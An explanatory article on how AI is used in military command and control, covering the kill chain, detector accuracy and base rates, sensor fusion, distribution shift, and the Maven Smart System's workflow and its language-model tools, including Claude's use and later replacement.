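# Artificial Intelligence in Military Command and Control: Sensor Data, Decision Support and Human Judgement

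## What is command and control, and what is AI asked to do in it?

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and equipment a commander uses to direct military forces. Over the past decade, armed forces have begun to add artificial intelligence to it. The software searches drone and satellite images for objects of military interest, combines reports from many sources on one map, and proposes targets, weapons and plans to officers, who still make the decisions.

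Under NATO's official definition, command and control means that a commander uses authority to direct the forces assigned to a mission. *AI in Military C2-Systems*, by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues, reports a common complaint that this wording is circular and dwells too much on control. The American definition, reproduced in NIST's *Command and Control*, adds personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. US doctrine treats command as lawful authority over subordinates, while Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* interprets control as a form of communication that carries the commander's decisions to the forces. The researchers McCann and Pigeau, whom van Rijn and colleagues cite, distinguish the two more sharply, treating command as an expression of human will and control as the structures and processes that command devises to manage risk.

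On that reading, nearly everything AI does in a headquarters is part of control. A commander can have a machine sort reports without giving up any authority. It is harder to say whether that authority still means much once software has chosen which targets the commander sees.

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means collecting and interpreting information about an enemy and a battlefield from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted radio or people on the ground. C4ISR adds command, control, communications and computers to ISR, covering everything from the sensor to the commander's screen. C4I leaves out surveillance and reconnaissance.

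### One missile launcher, six steps

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The US Air Force's six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list dates back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, the service's chief of staff, predicted that by about 2025 armed forces would be able to find, fix or track, and target any moving object on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The launcher in the example below is invented, but the division of labour comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

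A drone is watching a stretch of road that planners had marked as a likely place for missile launchers. Its crew notices a long vehicle backing out of a barn. This is the *find* step, and the vehicle is still only a possible target. The step depends on earlier guidance because, under the doctrine, commanders should not send sensors out without some idea of what they may collect.

To *fix* the vehicle, people have to establish what it is and where it is, precisely enough to target it with a weapon. This is the job of the combat operations division, the part of the air headquarters that runs the current day's fighting. Its officers may divert a radar aircraft to take a second look. If that would disrupt the aircraft's planned task too much, they refer the decision to the air component commander, the general in charge of all the air forces in the campaign. Analysts then compare the video with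 the radar return and perhaps an intercepted call. Combining reports from several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. The analysts try to determine whether the vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type it is and, if they can, what its crew intends. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed.

During the *track* step the sensors keep the launcher in continuous view. If it drives into a tunnel and the operators lose it, they must fix it again, and possibly find it again. Analysts can also run the sensor recording backwards to trace the launcher to the depot it came from.

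The *target* step, despite its name, consists of choosing a weapon and getting permission to use it. Targeteers, the specialists who match weapons to targets, work out what would destroy the launcher and estimate the harm to anyone nearby. The division checks the location against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement (the directives that limit when and how forces may fight) and the law of war. The joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign, may keep the power to approve the attack or delegate it to the air component commander, who may delegate it again to the chief of the combat operations division. For some sensitive targets, approval must come from above the joint force commander. The target step can be the longest of the six. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* cautions that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and that a legal assessment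 must come before any engagement.

Then, in the *engage* step, the division confirms once more that the launcher is hostile and sends the order to a fighter pilot already in the air, who attacks. The drone stays to look at the wreckage, and analysts *assess* whether the launcher is out of action or needs a second strike.

Most of the work in command and control is comparing and checking information, looking things up and passing messages, often under time pressure. Armed forces want software to take over or speed up this work.

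### Planned targets and sudden ones

The launcher is a case of dynamic targeting, which deals with targets identified too late to include in the plan. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff know about early enough to include. The two follow essentially the same steps and differ only in the time available. Air Force doctrine warns against assuming that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for vehicles.

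For deliberate air attacks, that time is long. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out the standard American timetable, which runs 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Planners spend about 24 of those hours developing and ranking targets, and another 30, partly overlapping, matching targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts and refuelling tankers. The last stage produces the air tasking order, the document that assigns every mission for a 24-hour period. A headquarters usually works on five such orders at once: one being flown, one or more being assessed and the rest in preparation.

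The timetable dates from the Vietnam War. One of the two CSET authors watched it repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, the American commander, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Dynamic targeting is quicker, but it can handle only a few targets because only a few aircraft wait on alert. A commander who wants several dozen known targets hit tomorrow instead of next week has too many for the alert aircraft and has asked too late to include them in the regular plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could help here by revising the plan when people cannot do so in time.

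Rushing is risky even without AI. The Air Force doctrine lists friendly fire, harm to civilians, duplicated attacks and crews flying with less protection among the risks of a compressed timeline. Planners may also give less thought to details such as fuse settings and the direction of attack. The doctrine warns that staff absorbed in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing", hitting what is on the list without a strategy.

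### Boyd's loop

The belief that the faster side wins owes much to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who lectured in retirement on why armies win and lose. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a set of briefing slides from 1987 that Air University Press published after his death, treats combat as a contest between two decision cycles. Each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts, then starts again. This cycle is usually called the OODA loop, after its initials. To win, Boyd argued, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", or better still get inside their cycle.

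Speed works through its psychological effect on the opponent. By the time the slower side acts, the situation it observed has changed, so it reacts too much or too little and eventually becomes confused. Boyd's examples included the American F-86 fighter against the MiG-15 over Korea and the German blitzkrieg of 1940.

Most people know Boyd's OODA loop as four arrows in a circle, with the advice to go round it quickly. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, says Boyd never drew that diagram. Boyd's own sketch, from 1995, has feedback running through it and a large box for orientation, where culture, past experience and new information combine. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) likewise finds that Boyd's later lectures attribute advantage to disrupting an opponent's orientation, not to speed alone. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power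 centre, expresses doubt that the loop scales beyond one pilot against another. The loop is nevertheless still used, and *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) applies it to operations with AI.

The loop also shows roughly where software fits. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places it mainly in observing and orienting, where it sifts raw intelligence and assembles a picture, and then in deciding, where it can generate and rank options. Van Rijn and colleagues sort the same work by output into description, prediction and prescription. In the launcher example, labelling the vehicle in the video is description, estimating where it will be in ten minutes is prediction, and recommending an aircraft to attack it is prescription.

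### What a decision support system does

A decision support system gathers information, presents it and recommends options, and leaves the decision to a person. Such systems have existed since the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees that people wrote by hand; newer ones learn patterns from data. There is no agreed definition of the AI-supported kind. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco offer a working one, under which a system has to perform all six of these functions:

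| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds in near real time and connects them in one store | Drone video, unit positions, weather reports and social media posts |
| Generate | Draws from the store what a particular user needs | An air defender sees which aircraft may be a threat and which units could intercept them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watch officer rearranges a screen to suit the night's task |
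| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Once a person approves, the software sends target data and fire orders to an artillery unit |
| Share | Passes all or part of the store to other authorised users | An ally receives a version without the material it may not see |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older military systems | The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported command software, connects to the Army's artillery-control system, so nobody has to retype coordinates |

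Much of this is data handling, and a good part of it would be useful even without machine learning. In the two tasks the CSET study examined, ammunition resupply and the air tasking cycle, the main obstacle was getting the data rather than writing the software. Much of that data sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

Wood and colleagues define an autonomous weapon as a system that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. The same image-recognition model could support a human decision, by drawing a box round the launcher and suggesting a jet, or form part of an autonomous weapon, in a missile that recognises the launcher and dives at it. Wood and colleagues argue that the concerns about limited forms of autonomy are mostly about reliability and predictability. With software that recommends targets, they fear that people will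 leave the moral work of choosing who may die to the software while formally keeping the decision.

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot attack until someone approves, *on the loop* when the system attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene. Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition. But this only requires a person's approval, however brief their review. An officer is in the loop whether they study the launcher for twenty minutes or approve the attack after five seconds.

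### From expert systems to Project Maven

The United States was already using military AI in the 1980s, when it fielded two air defence systems, Patriot on land and Aegis at sea, that contained expert systems. Expert systems are programs that apply rules written in advance by specialists. Once operators switched on the automatic mode, Patriot and Aegis could engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves. That makes them autonomous systems with people on the loop, used for a narrow job in which a human might well be too slow.

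AI was brought into intelligence work because there was too much data for analysts to review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones had more cameras recording than there were trained analysts to watch, and some of the footage collected around the clock was never reviewed. No military figures are public, but CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, offers a commercial comparison. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Pulling the data together was also a problem. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who became Project Maven's founding director, recalled that people spent about 97 per cent of their time on this and 3 per cent on analysis. His figures are a recollection, not a measurement, but they fit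 the account of analysts walking between terminals with printouts.

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against the company's involvement in military AI. Palantir, a data-integration company, joined soon afterwards and has been the main industrial partner since. Maven is the whole programme, which includes recognising targets in imagery, while the Maven Smart System is the command software that grew out of it.

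Since 2019 the Pentagon has pursued what it now calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, which aims to link the sensors and weapons of all the American services and their allies. One service's drone could then spot a launcher and send its location straight to another service's artillery. CJADC2 is a goal rather than a single product, and its progress is hard to judge. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and no concrete goals for measuring progress. It also found that the services were duplicating one another's work and that restrictive data rules were hindering the effort.

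## How does software find objects and patterns in sensor data?

In the launcher example, a drone crew noticed the vehicle by eye. An object detector can do this first step in software. It is a program trained on pictures in which people have drawn a box round each object and named it. During training, the program guesses, a formula measures how far the guess is from the human label, and small corrections to millions of internal numbers reduce the error next time. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, says a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

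For each new video frame, the trained detector produces a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The screen shows only the boxes that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System displays these boxes in yellow over the live video. A low threshold raises recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, but it also lets through more false detections. This usually lowers precision, the share of displayed boxes that are correct.

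A score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a calibrated detector as one whose predictions at 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. Developers can check this by counting correct and incorrect predictions on images they have already labelled, but the result often no longer holds when conditions change.

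Detection establishes that an object is present, while classification, a separate and usually harder stage, determines what type of object it is. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, says the label "tank" is enough for many intelligence purposes. Choosing a target, however, may depend on telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian-made tanks (Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*). Training software to make such fine distinctions requires images that are hard to get and that go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment.

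### Changes and tracks

Change detection compares two images of the same place taken at different times. The software aligns them so that each patch of ground falls on the same pixel in both, corrects for differences in light and season, and marks whatever still differs. An analyst can then check a new earth bank or an emptied garage without searching the whole scene. However, the method also marks long shadows, melted snow and moved cars, and it misses a launcher that stood in the same spot in both images.

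To follow a truck, software has to join separate detections into a track. It uses the truck's last position and speed to predict where the truck should be in the next frame, then looks for a detection near that point. If it finds one, it treats it as the same truck and combines the predicted and measured positions, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. If it finds none, it carries the prediction forward with a growing margin of error, and after a while it drops the track.

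A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 170 metres during ten seconds under trees, so the software has to search that much road to find it again. If two similar trucks pass under the same bridge, the software can swap their identities. The line on the screen still looks unbroken, but an analyst who follows it back to find the launcher's depot will end up at the other truck's garage.

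### Why most alarms about rare objects are false

Suppose an area contains 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector has a recall of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flags one in a hundred vehicles that are not launchers. It finds 95 launchers but also flags 999 of the 99,900 other vehicles, so about 9 per cent of its 1,094 alarms are correct.

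The detector is good, but ordinary vehicles are so common that 1 per cent of them outnumber all the launchers ten to one. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, about 49 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. This is a practical reason the find step depends on earlier guidance.

Adding a second sensor also helps, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. It is easiest to use with odds:

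*odds after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm from a launcher ÷ chance of an alarm from another vehicle)*

Before any alarm, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 999. The detector's alarm multiplies them by 95 (0.95 ÷ 0.01), which gives 95 to 999, the same 9 per cent as before. If a radar with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false alarm rate then scans the flagged vehicles, its alarm multiplies the odds by another 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05), to 1,710 to 999, or about 63 per cent. The radar confirms about 85 of the 95 flagged launchers and only 50 of the 999 false alarms. But about 15 launchers in the area now go unconfirmed, up from the five that the first detector missed.

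Multiplying in this way assumes that the two sensors make their mistakes independently, which is often untrue. For example, a lorry carrying a long pipe may resemble a launcher on both video and radar. The table shows how precision changes as more of the mistakes overlap, if the radar still confirms 90 per cent of the launchers.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the radar repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
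|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent mistakes) | 50 | 63% |
| 20% | 200 | 30% |
| 50% | 500 | 15% |
| 100% | 999 | 8% |

In the bottom row the radar has made things slightly worse, because it removes some launchers and no false alarms. Yet its overall false alarm rate can still be 5 per cent in every row. At that rate it wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary vehicles, and these can include all 999 of the other sensor's false alarms. Testing each sensor separately would therefore not reveal the problem, and software that assumes the sensors' errors are independent would display 63 per cent in all four rows. The same problem arises in written intelligence when two reports that seem to confirm each other both come from one intercepted call.

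Fusion also depends on both sensors detecting the same vehicle. If the radar return came from a truck 40 metres further on, the second alarm does not confirm the first.

### Linking records and spotting the unusual

Armed forces also hold records about people and units, such as names, phone numbers, number plates, addresses and interrogation reports. Software compares two records field by field to decide whether they describe the same person. A match on a rare value, such as a phone number, is much stronger evidence than a match on a common first name. The software adds up the evidence and links the pairs that score above a threshold.

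Linking records from different sources can reveal things that nobody had noticed. American forces in Afghanistan began using Palantir's data platform in 2011, and by combining sources it showed that they had raided one location at least 20 times, according to Manson's book as recounted in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). But the base-rate problem is severe, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of records. Ten thousand records make about 50 million pairs. If the software wrongly links one pair in 100,000, it creates about 500 false links, and each can attach one person's phone calls to somebody else's file.

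Anomaly detection software records what is normal for a place, a vehicle or a person and flags departures from it, so it needs no picture of the thing it is looking for. Analysts call a record of somebody's daily routine a pattern of life. In Defense One (2025), NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said Maven might in future catch, for example, an enemy truck where nobody expected one, or a weapons plant that is suddenly very busy or very quiet. *Raven Sentry*, an article from the US Army War College, describes an earlier Army tool that went further and tried to predict where insurgents in Afghanistan would attack next.

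An anomaly is only something unusual, though. A family that leaves home at three in the morning may be fleeing or driving to a hospital. In wartime, the record of what is normal also goes out of date quickly because shelling and power cuts change everyone's routine at once.

### Where language models come in

Large language models work mostly on the output of the other tools. An analyst might ask which units have moved towards a river since Tuesday. The software searches the stored reports for relevant passages, or turns the question into a database query, and the model writes an answer from the results. Wood and colleagues describe one such product, Palantir's MetaConstellation. According to the company, it lets users ask questions in plain language and alerts them when conditions they have set are met.

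Language models can also take detections as text, with each line giving a time, place, label and score. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that the models can process thousands of these detections and find patterns over time. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says language models sped up the steps around the target search in the war with Iran, while computer vision still found the objects in imagery.

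If a language model receives the 1,094 alarms from the example, 999 of them are false. If many of the false alarms come from the same timber yard, the model may write an articulate summary saying that a launcher unit is assembling there. CSET warns in a separate report on decision support for commanders that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. An analyst can catch such an error only by checking the original images.

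### When the ground looks different

All the figures in the launcher example assume that recall and false alarm rates stay as they were in testing, which is true only as long as the new images resemble the training images. A detector uses whatever separated the categories during training, which can include the background. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists road layouts, vehicle types, lighting, image resolution and camera angle among the differences that reduce accuracy. Infrared cameras depend less on daylight, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports substantial mismatches between infrared datasets as well.

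In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a Chinese radar experiment that measured how much accuracy drops when vehicles appear in settings absent from the training images. The team flew radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings and collected more than 190,000 images. When training and test images came from the same mix of conditions, the best of ten classification methods identified the vehicle type correctly 96 per cent of the time. The team then trained the methods on vehicles standing on open ground and tested them in a city, a factory and a wood. The best method in this second test was right only 34 per cent of the time. The method that had scored 96 per cent fell to about 20 per cent, and in the wood it scored 2.7 per cent, roughly what guessing among 40 types would give.

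The viewing angle also mattered. Methods trained on images taken from a shallow angle of 15 degrees scored at most 21 per cent on images taken from 60 degrees. Changing the radar frequency lowered scores much less. More than half of the research on radar recognition still uses an American dataset from the 1990s that shows vehicles on flat grass. Methods score close to 99 per cent on that dataset, so high published scores in this field deserve some suspicion.

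*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a public test on military footage. It tested publicly available detectors on 80 videos of people and vehicles, including tanks, from a French military site and a Norwegian test range. The detectors had not been trained on the footage and only had to tell people from vehicles. The best one scored 29 out of 100 on average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. On small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 under a stricter version of the measure.

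Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial footage from 17.5 to 27.1, but its score on footage shot from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9. These scores understate what the software could do in practice, partly because some boxes lost marks for leaving out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters to someone who just wants to know that a tank is there. The team was also testing civilian models, to find out whether armed forces still need their own training data, and concluded that they do.

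A model's confidence can stay high as its accuracy falls, so a high confidence threshold may not screen out wrong answers. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 models that sort satellite and aerial images into categories such as land types, adding increasing amounts of simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 per cent, but confidence stayed so high that a threshold would have let nearly every answer through. Two standard corrections failed to prevent the decline. A third roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The team also reviewed 152 papers presenting models of this kind and found that none had measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy.

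A missed launcher is harder for an analyst to notice than a false alarm, because nothing appears on the screen to check. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector for self-driving cars whose threshold developers had set using familiar images. On a new set of images, most of its errors were missed objects.

The usual remedy is more training on local images. Where those are scarce, developers generate artificial ones. Fang and colleagues did this for aerial vehicle detection and improved on ordinary training by 4 to 23 per cent. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) applies the idea to military vehicles in snow, dust and fog. Other tools warn users when incoming images no longer resemble the training set. According to *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026),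 tools that judge a whole batch of images generally detect the change better than tools that judge single images, which are quicker but only modestly effective.

### How accurate are the military's own detectors?

One often-cited figure comes from 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental recognition program. The program had learned from one sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle. When the testers switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90 per cent in the title was the program's own confidence, not a measured success rate. Simpson blamed the training data. His 25 per cent figure is a spoken estimate about one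 prototype, but it fits later research on changes of angle and misplaced confidence.

The second concerns Maven. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, the software's rate of correct identification was roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and it fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. A 2026 article in Air Force Times repeats these numbers in the present tense, although they are at least two years old. "Correct identification" could mean precision, recall or something else, so nobody can use the 60 per cent figure in a calculation like the one above.

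Manson's reporting describes how detection software performed in different countries. When special forces first used Maven in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, Kraus writes, although during one raid it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan did so 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In February 2022 the algorithms were not ready for snow or for tanks in Ukraine. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, which then began to find Russian vehicles. Models that perform poorly in a new place can improve quickly, provided that somebody notices the problem and has new images to train them on.

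No newer official accuracy figures for Maven appear to be public. The programme's budget is classified, and the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven's computer vision with "high accuracy". MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported in 2025 that the agency had set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from Maven, so NGA presumably has its own test results.

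Outside judgements of the technology differ. Pierson calls it mature and blames institutions for the slow uptake. Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, is more cautious, saying that algorithms can outdo people in the quantity of material they search, "but not necessarily in accuracy". Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are still camouflaged. Maven has surely changed since 2024, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

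### Launchers and "militants"

Analysts can check whether a vehicle is a launcher by sending a second drone, waiting for the vehicle to move or examining the wreckage afterwards, and developers can use the answer to correct the training data. The label "militant" is harder to check because it describes what a person does and which organisation they belong to, which a photograph cannot establish. Software has to infer it from phone contacts, movements and associates, as Israel's Lavender system did for people in Gaza.

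The training examples for such a system come from earlier intelligence judgements. If analysts had put some police officers or relatives of fighters on the list, the software would learn to flag people like them, and it would pass a test scored against the same list. A score of 90 per cent would mean that the software matched the analysts' judgements nine times out of ten, whether or not those judgements were right. CSET similarly distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, which lack accurate models and directly observed data.

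Many military labels combine observation with inference. A satellite image can show a building's roof and the cars outside, but an analyst has to infer who works there. The more a label depends on inference, the harder it is to estimate recall and the false alarm rate, and without both figures no one can use Bayes' rule to calculate the odds that an alarm is right.

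## How does the Maven Smart System take a detection through to an order?

After a detector draws a box round a vehicle, someone has to check the box, put the vehicle forward as a target, choose a weapon, get approval, pass on the order and look at the result. American staffs used to do this by moving each case from one program to another, but the Maven Smart System puts the steps on one screen.

Public accounts of how Maven works come mostly from people who sell or run it. Palantir has published demonstrations and blog posts, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software in March 2026. CSIS is independent of both, but its explainer relies on such demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documentation and Manson's interviews. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, a former senior defence official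 called Stanley's video an "extended Palantir commercial" and said it did not show everything the system does.

### The launcher on Maven's screen

Suppose the drone watching the launcher's barn sends its video to Maven. Maven puts the video on a shared map with radar, intercepted signals and written reports. At Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Users choose which kinds of data to display, so someone who hides a layer to clear a crowded map can no longer see the data on it.

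The vision models search the video and draw a box around the launcher. An analyst then has to confirm or correct the label. CSIS says the software makes this quick, but the time adds up over many alarms. If the models raise the 1,094 alarms from the earlier example and an analyst spends 30 seconds on each, checking them all takes about nine hours. A headquarters that cannot spare the time can raise the detection threshold and miss some real launchers, or check each box less carefully.

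Once the analyst accepts the label, the launcher has to enter the process as a possible target. Stanley described this step as "left click, right click, left click. Magically, it becomes a detection". The detection then moves into a workflow, a fixed series of stages on the screen. Putting a target forward in this way is usually called nomination and is the least documented part of the sequence. Palantir lists "target management" among Maven's basic capabilities, but the published accounts of the demonstrations do not explain where staff check the no-strike list or get a legal assessment. The demonstrations may have left these checks out, but they still make it easy to forget that a detected vehicle is not yet a lawful target.

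Next, the software proposes ways to attack. It stores the positions and limits of friendly forces, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could reach the launcher. The criteria include time to strike, distance and fuel, according to CSIS. The figures in this table are invented.

| Option | Time to strike | Distance | Flying time left after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket battery | 6 minutes | 60 km | Does not apply |
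| Fighter on patrol | 9 minutes | 120 km | 10 minutes |
| Second fighter | 14 minutes | 190 km | 45 minutes |
| Armed drone | 25 minutes | 100 km | 6 hours |

The rocket battery can strike soonest and the drone latest, but the drone has the most fuel left of the aircraft. If analysts expect the launcher to stay in the open for 12 minutes, only the two fastest options can strike in time. The fighter on patrol cannot wait long if the drone crew loses sight of the launcher.

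The software has to combine these columns to produce a single ranking, and the public accounts do not explain how Maven weighs them. The ranking also cannot reflect facts that nobody has entered. If the fighter on patrol is protecting refuelling tankers and the data do not include that task, the software will offer the fighter as though it were free. The officer's job at this step is to compare the options, notice what the ranking leaves out and choose one.

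Someone with the authority to do so must then approve the attack. CSIS reports that a user can order the strike from the same screen. If the officer has chosen the rocket battery, Maven can send the target data to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the Army's artillery-control software, through the connection that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. This removes typing errors, but it also immediately passes on any mistake already in the coordinates. Soldiers at the battery still have to carry out the order.

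Afterwards, according to CSIS, the software shows drone video and other feeds on the same map, and the user monitors the effects. A person therefore still has to decide whether the launcher is out of action.

Stanley said staffs had previously needed "about eight or nine systems" for all this, with people moving detections between them by hand. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. These figures are loose, but they suggest that much of Maven's appeal comes from bringing programs together, whatever the quality of its detectors. In exercises, an Army corps using Maven reportedly matched a celebrated targeting operation from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

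Accounts differ on how far Maven has become a system for giving orders. A former senior defence official, interviewed for DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, distinguished a platform for sharing information from one for command and control. The official said that "doing targeting off of it", instead of drawing up targets there for people to review, could start in future and would be "a big deal". Yet in Stanley's demonstration and in CSIS's account, the user already goes from detection to attack without leaving Maven. Both could be right if Maven has this function but many headquarters still send their orders by older routes. The Pentagon has not said how many strike orders go through Maven.

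### What the language models do

Maven's users can also ask questions in plain language. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects Maven to large language models, which are separate parts that Palantir can replace.

Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes several tools built on this layer. Maven Threads lets people upload documents and analyse them. For example, an analyst might load forty interrogation reports and ask which mention a particular barn. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's information and tools.

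Maven Logic lets users build functions that use a language model, without programming. A sergeant in an intelligence section could use it to build a function that extracts any mention of missile vehicles from each new patrol report. Users can test functions in the tool before releasing them, but other people may come to rely on the sergeant's function without knowing how thoroughly the sergeant tested it.

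Language models can also suggest courses of action. In a demonstration that Palantir released in 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about conditions on the battlefield, receives information and proposed plans, and moves parts of a plan forward from the same window. Palantir had yet to build the features shown, but there is some evidence that comparable ones now exist. Batir, the former Maven technology chief at NGA, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 shows an AIP assistant taking in detections from drone sensors and recommending next steps. Neither source shows how often staffs accept the suggestions.

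Maven also helps staff decide what intelligence the United States may show its allies. Foreign disclosure rules require staff to establish whether a particular partner may receive a particular item, and the process is notoriously slow. Maven's Machine-Assisted Disclosure tool keeps the policies and requests in one place and automatically sends out products cleared for release. A language model helps users search the policies. If the launcher's location must reach an allied battery within minutes, faster disclosure could matter more than a faster detector. But a wrong answer about the rules could lead staff to withhold a warning from an ally or release intelligence they can't take back. CSIS thinks automating even parts of the process could speed it up considerably, but it reports no measured time savings.

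Much of the daily use is more routine. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. According to officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would occupy 25,000 people for an eight-hour day. However, "processes" may cover anything from storing a page for search to having a model summarise it.

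### Claude and the models that replaced it

Anthropic's Claude was the first of the leading commercial models to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude there through AIP, and according to a 2026 CSIS explainer, Claude was the model behind Maven's language functions up to the time of publication. American forces reportedly used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relays a CBS News report that the military also used Claude in the Iran war after the Trump administration had ordered agencies to phase it out.

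Claude's role in that war is less clear. Capital Brief, citing sources who spoke to The Washington Post, describes Claude as embedded in Maven, and Maven as providing "real-time targeting and target prioritisation". But Maven also contains vision models and ranking algorithms, so this does not show that Claude ranked the targets. In Manson's account, the language models played only a supporting role.

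Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, rejects the idea that AI picks the targets. "That's not what's happening", he said in a television interview quoted in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Even if he is right, the way software ranks targets can greatly affect which ones are attacked. If it ranks 500 possible targets and the staff have time to examine only the top 50, people still make every decision to attack, but they never consider the other 450.

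CSIS also raises the possibility that the government has used Claude to write or test Maven's code. Neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this.

The Pentagon dropped Claude after a dispute over limits on its military use, and in September 2026 an appeals court upheld Anthropic's blacklisting, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Replacing the model took some work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said earlier in the year that he could not easily turn on other models because connecting them to classified systems required so much integration.

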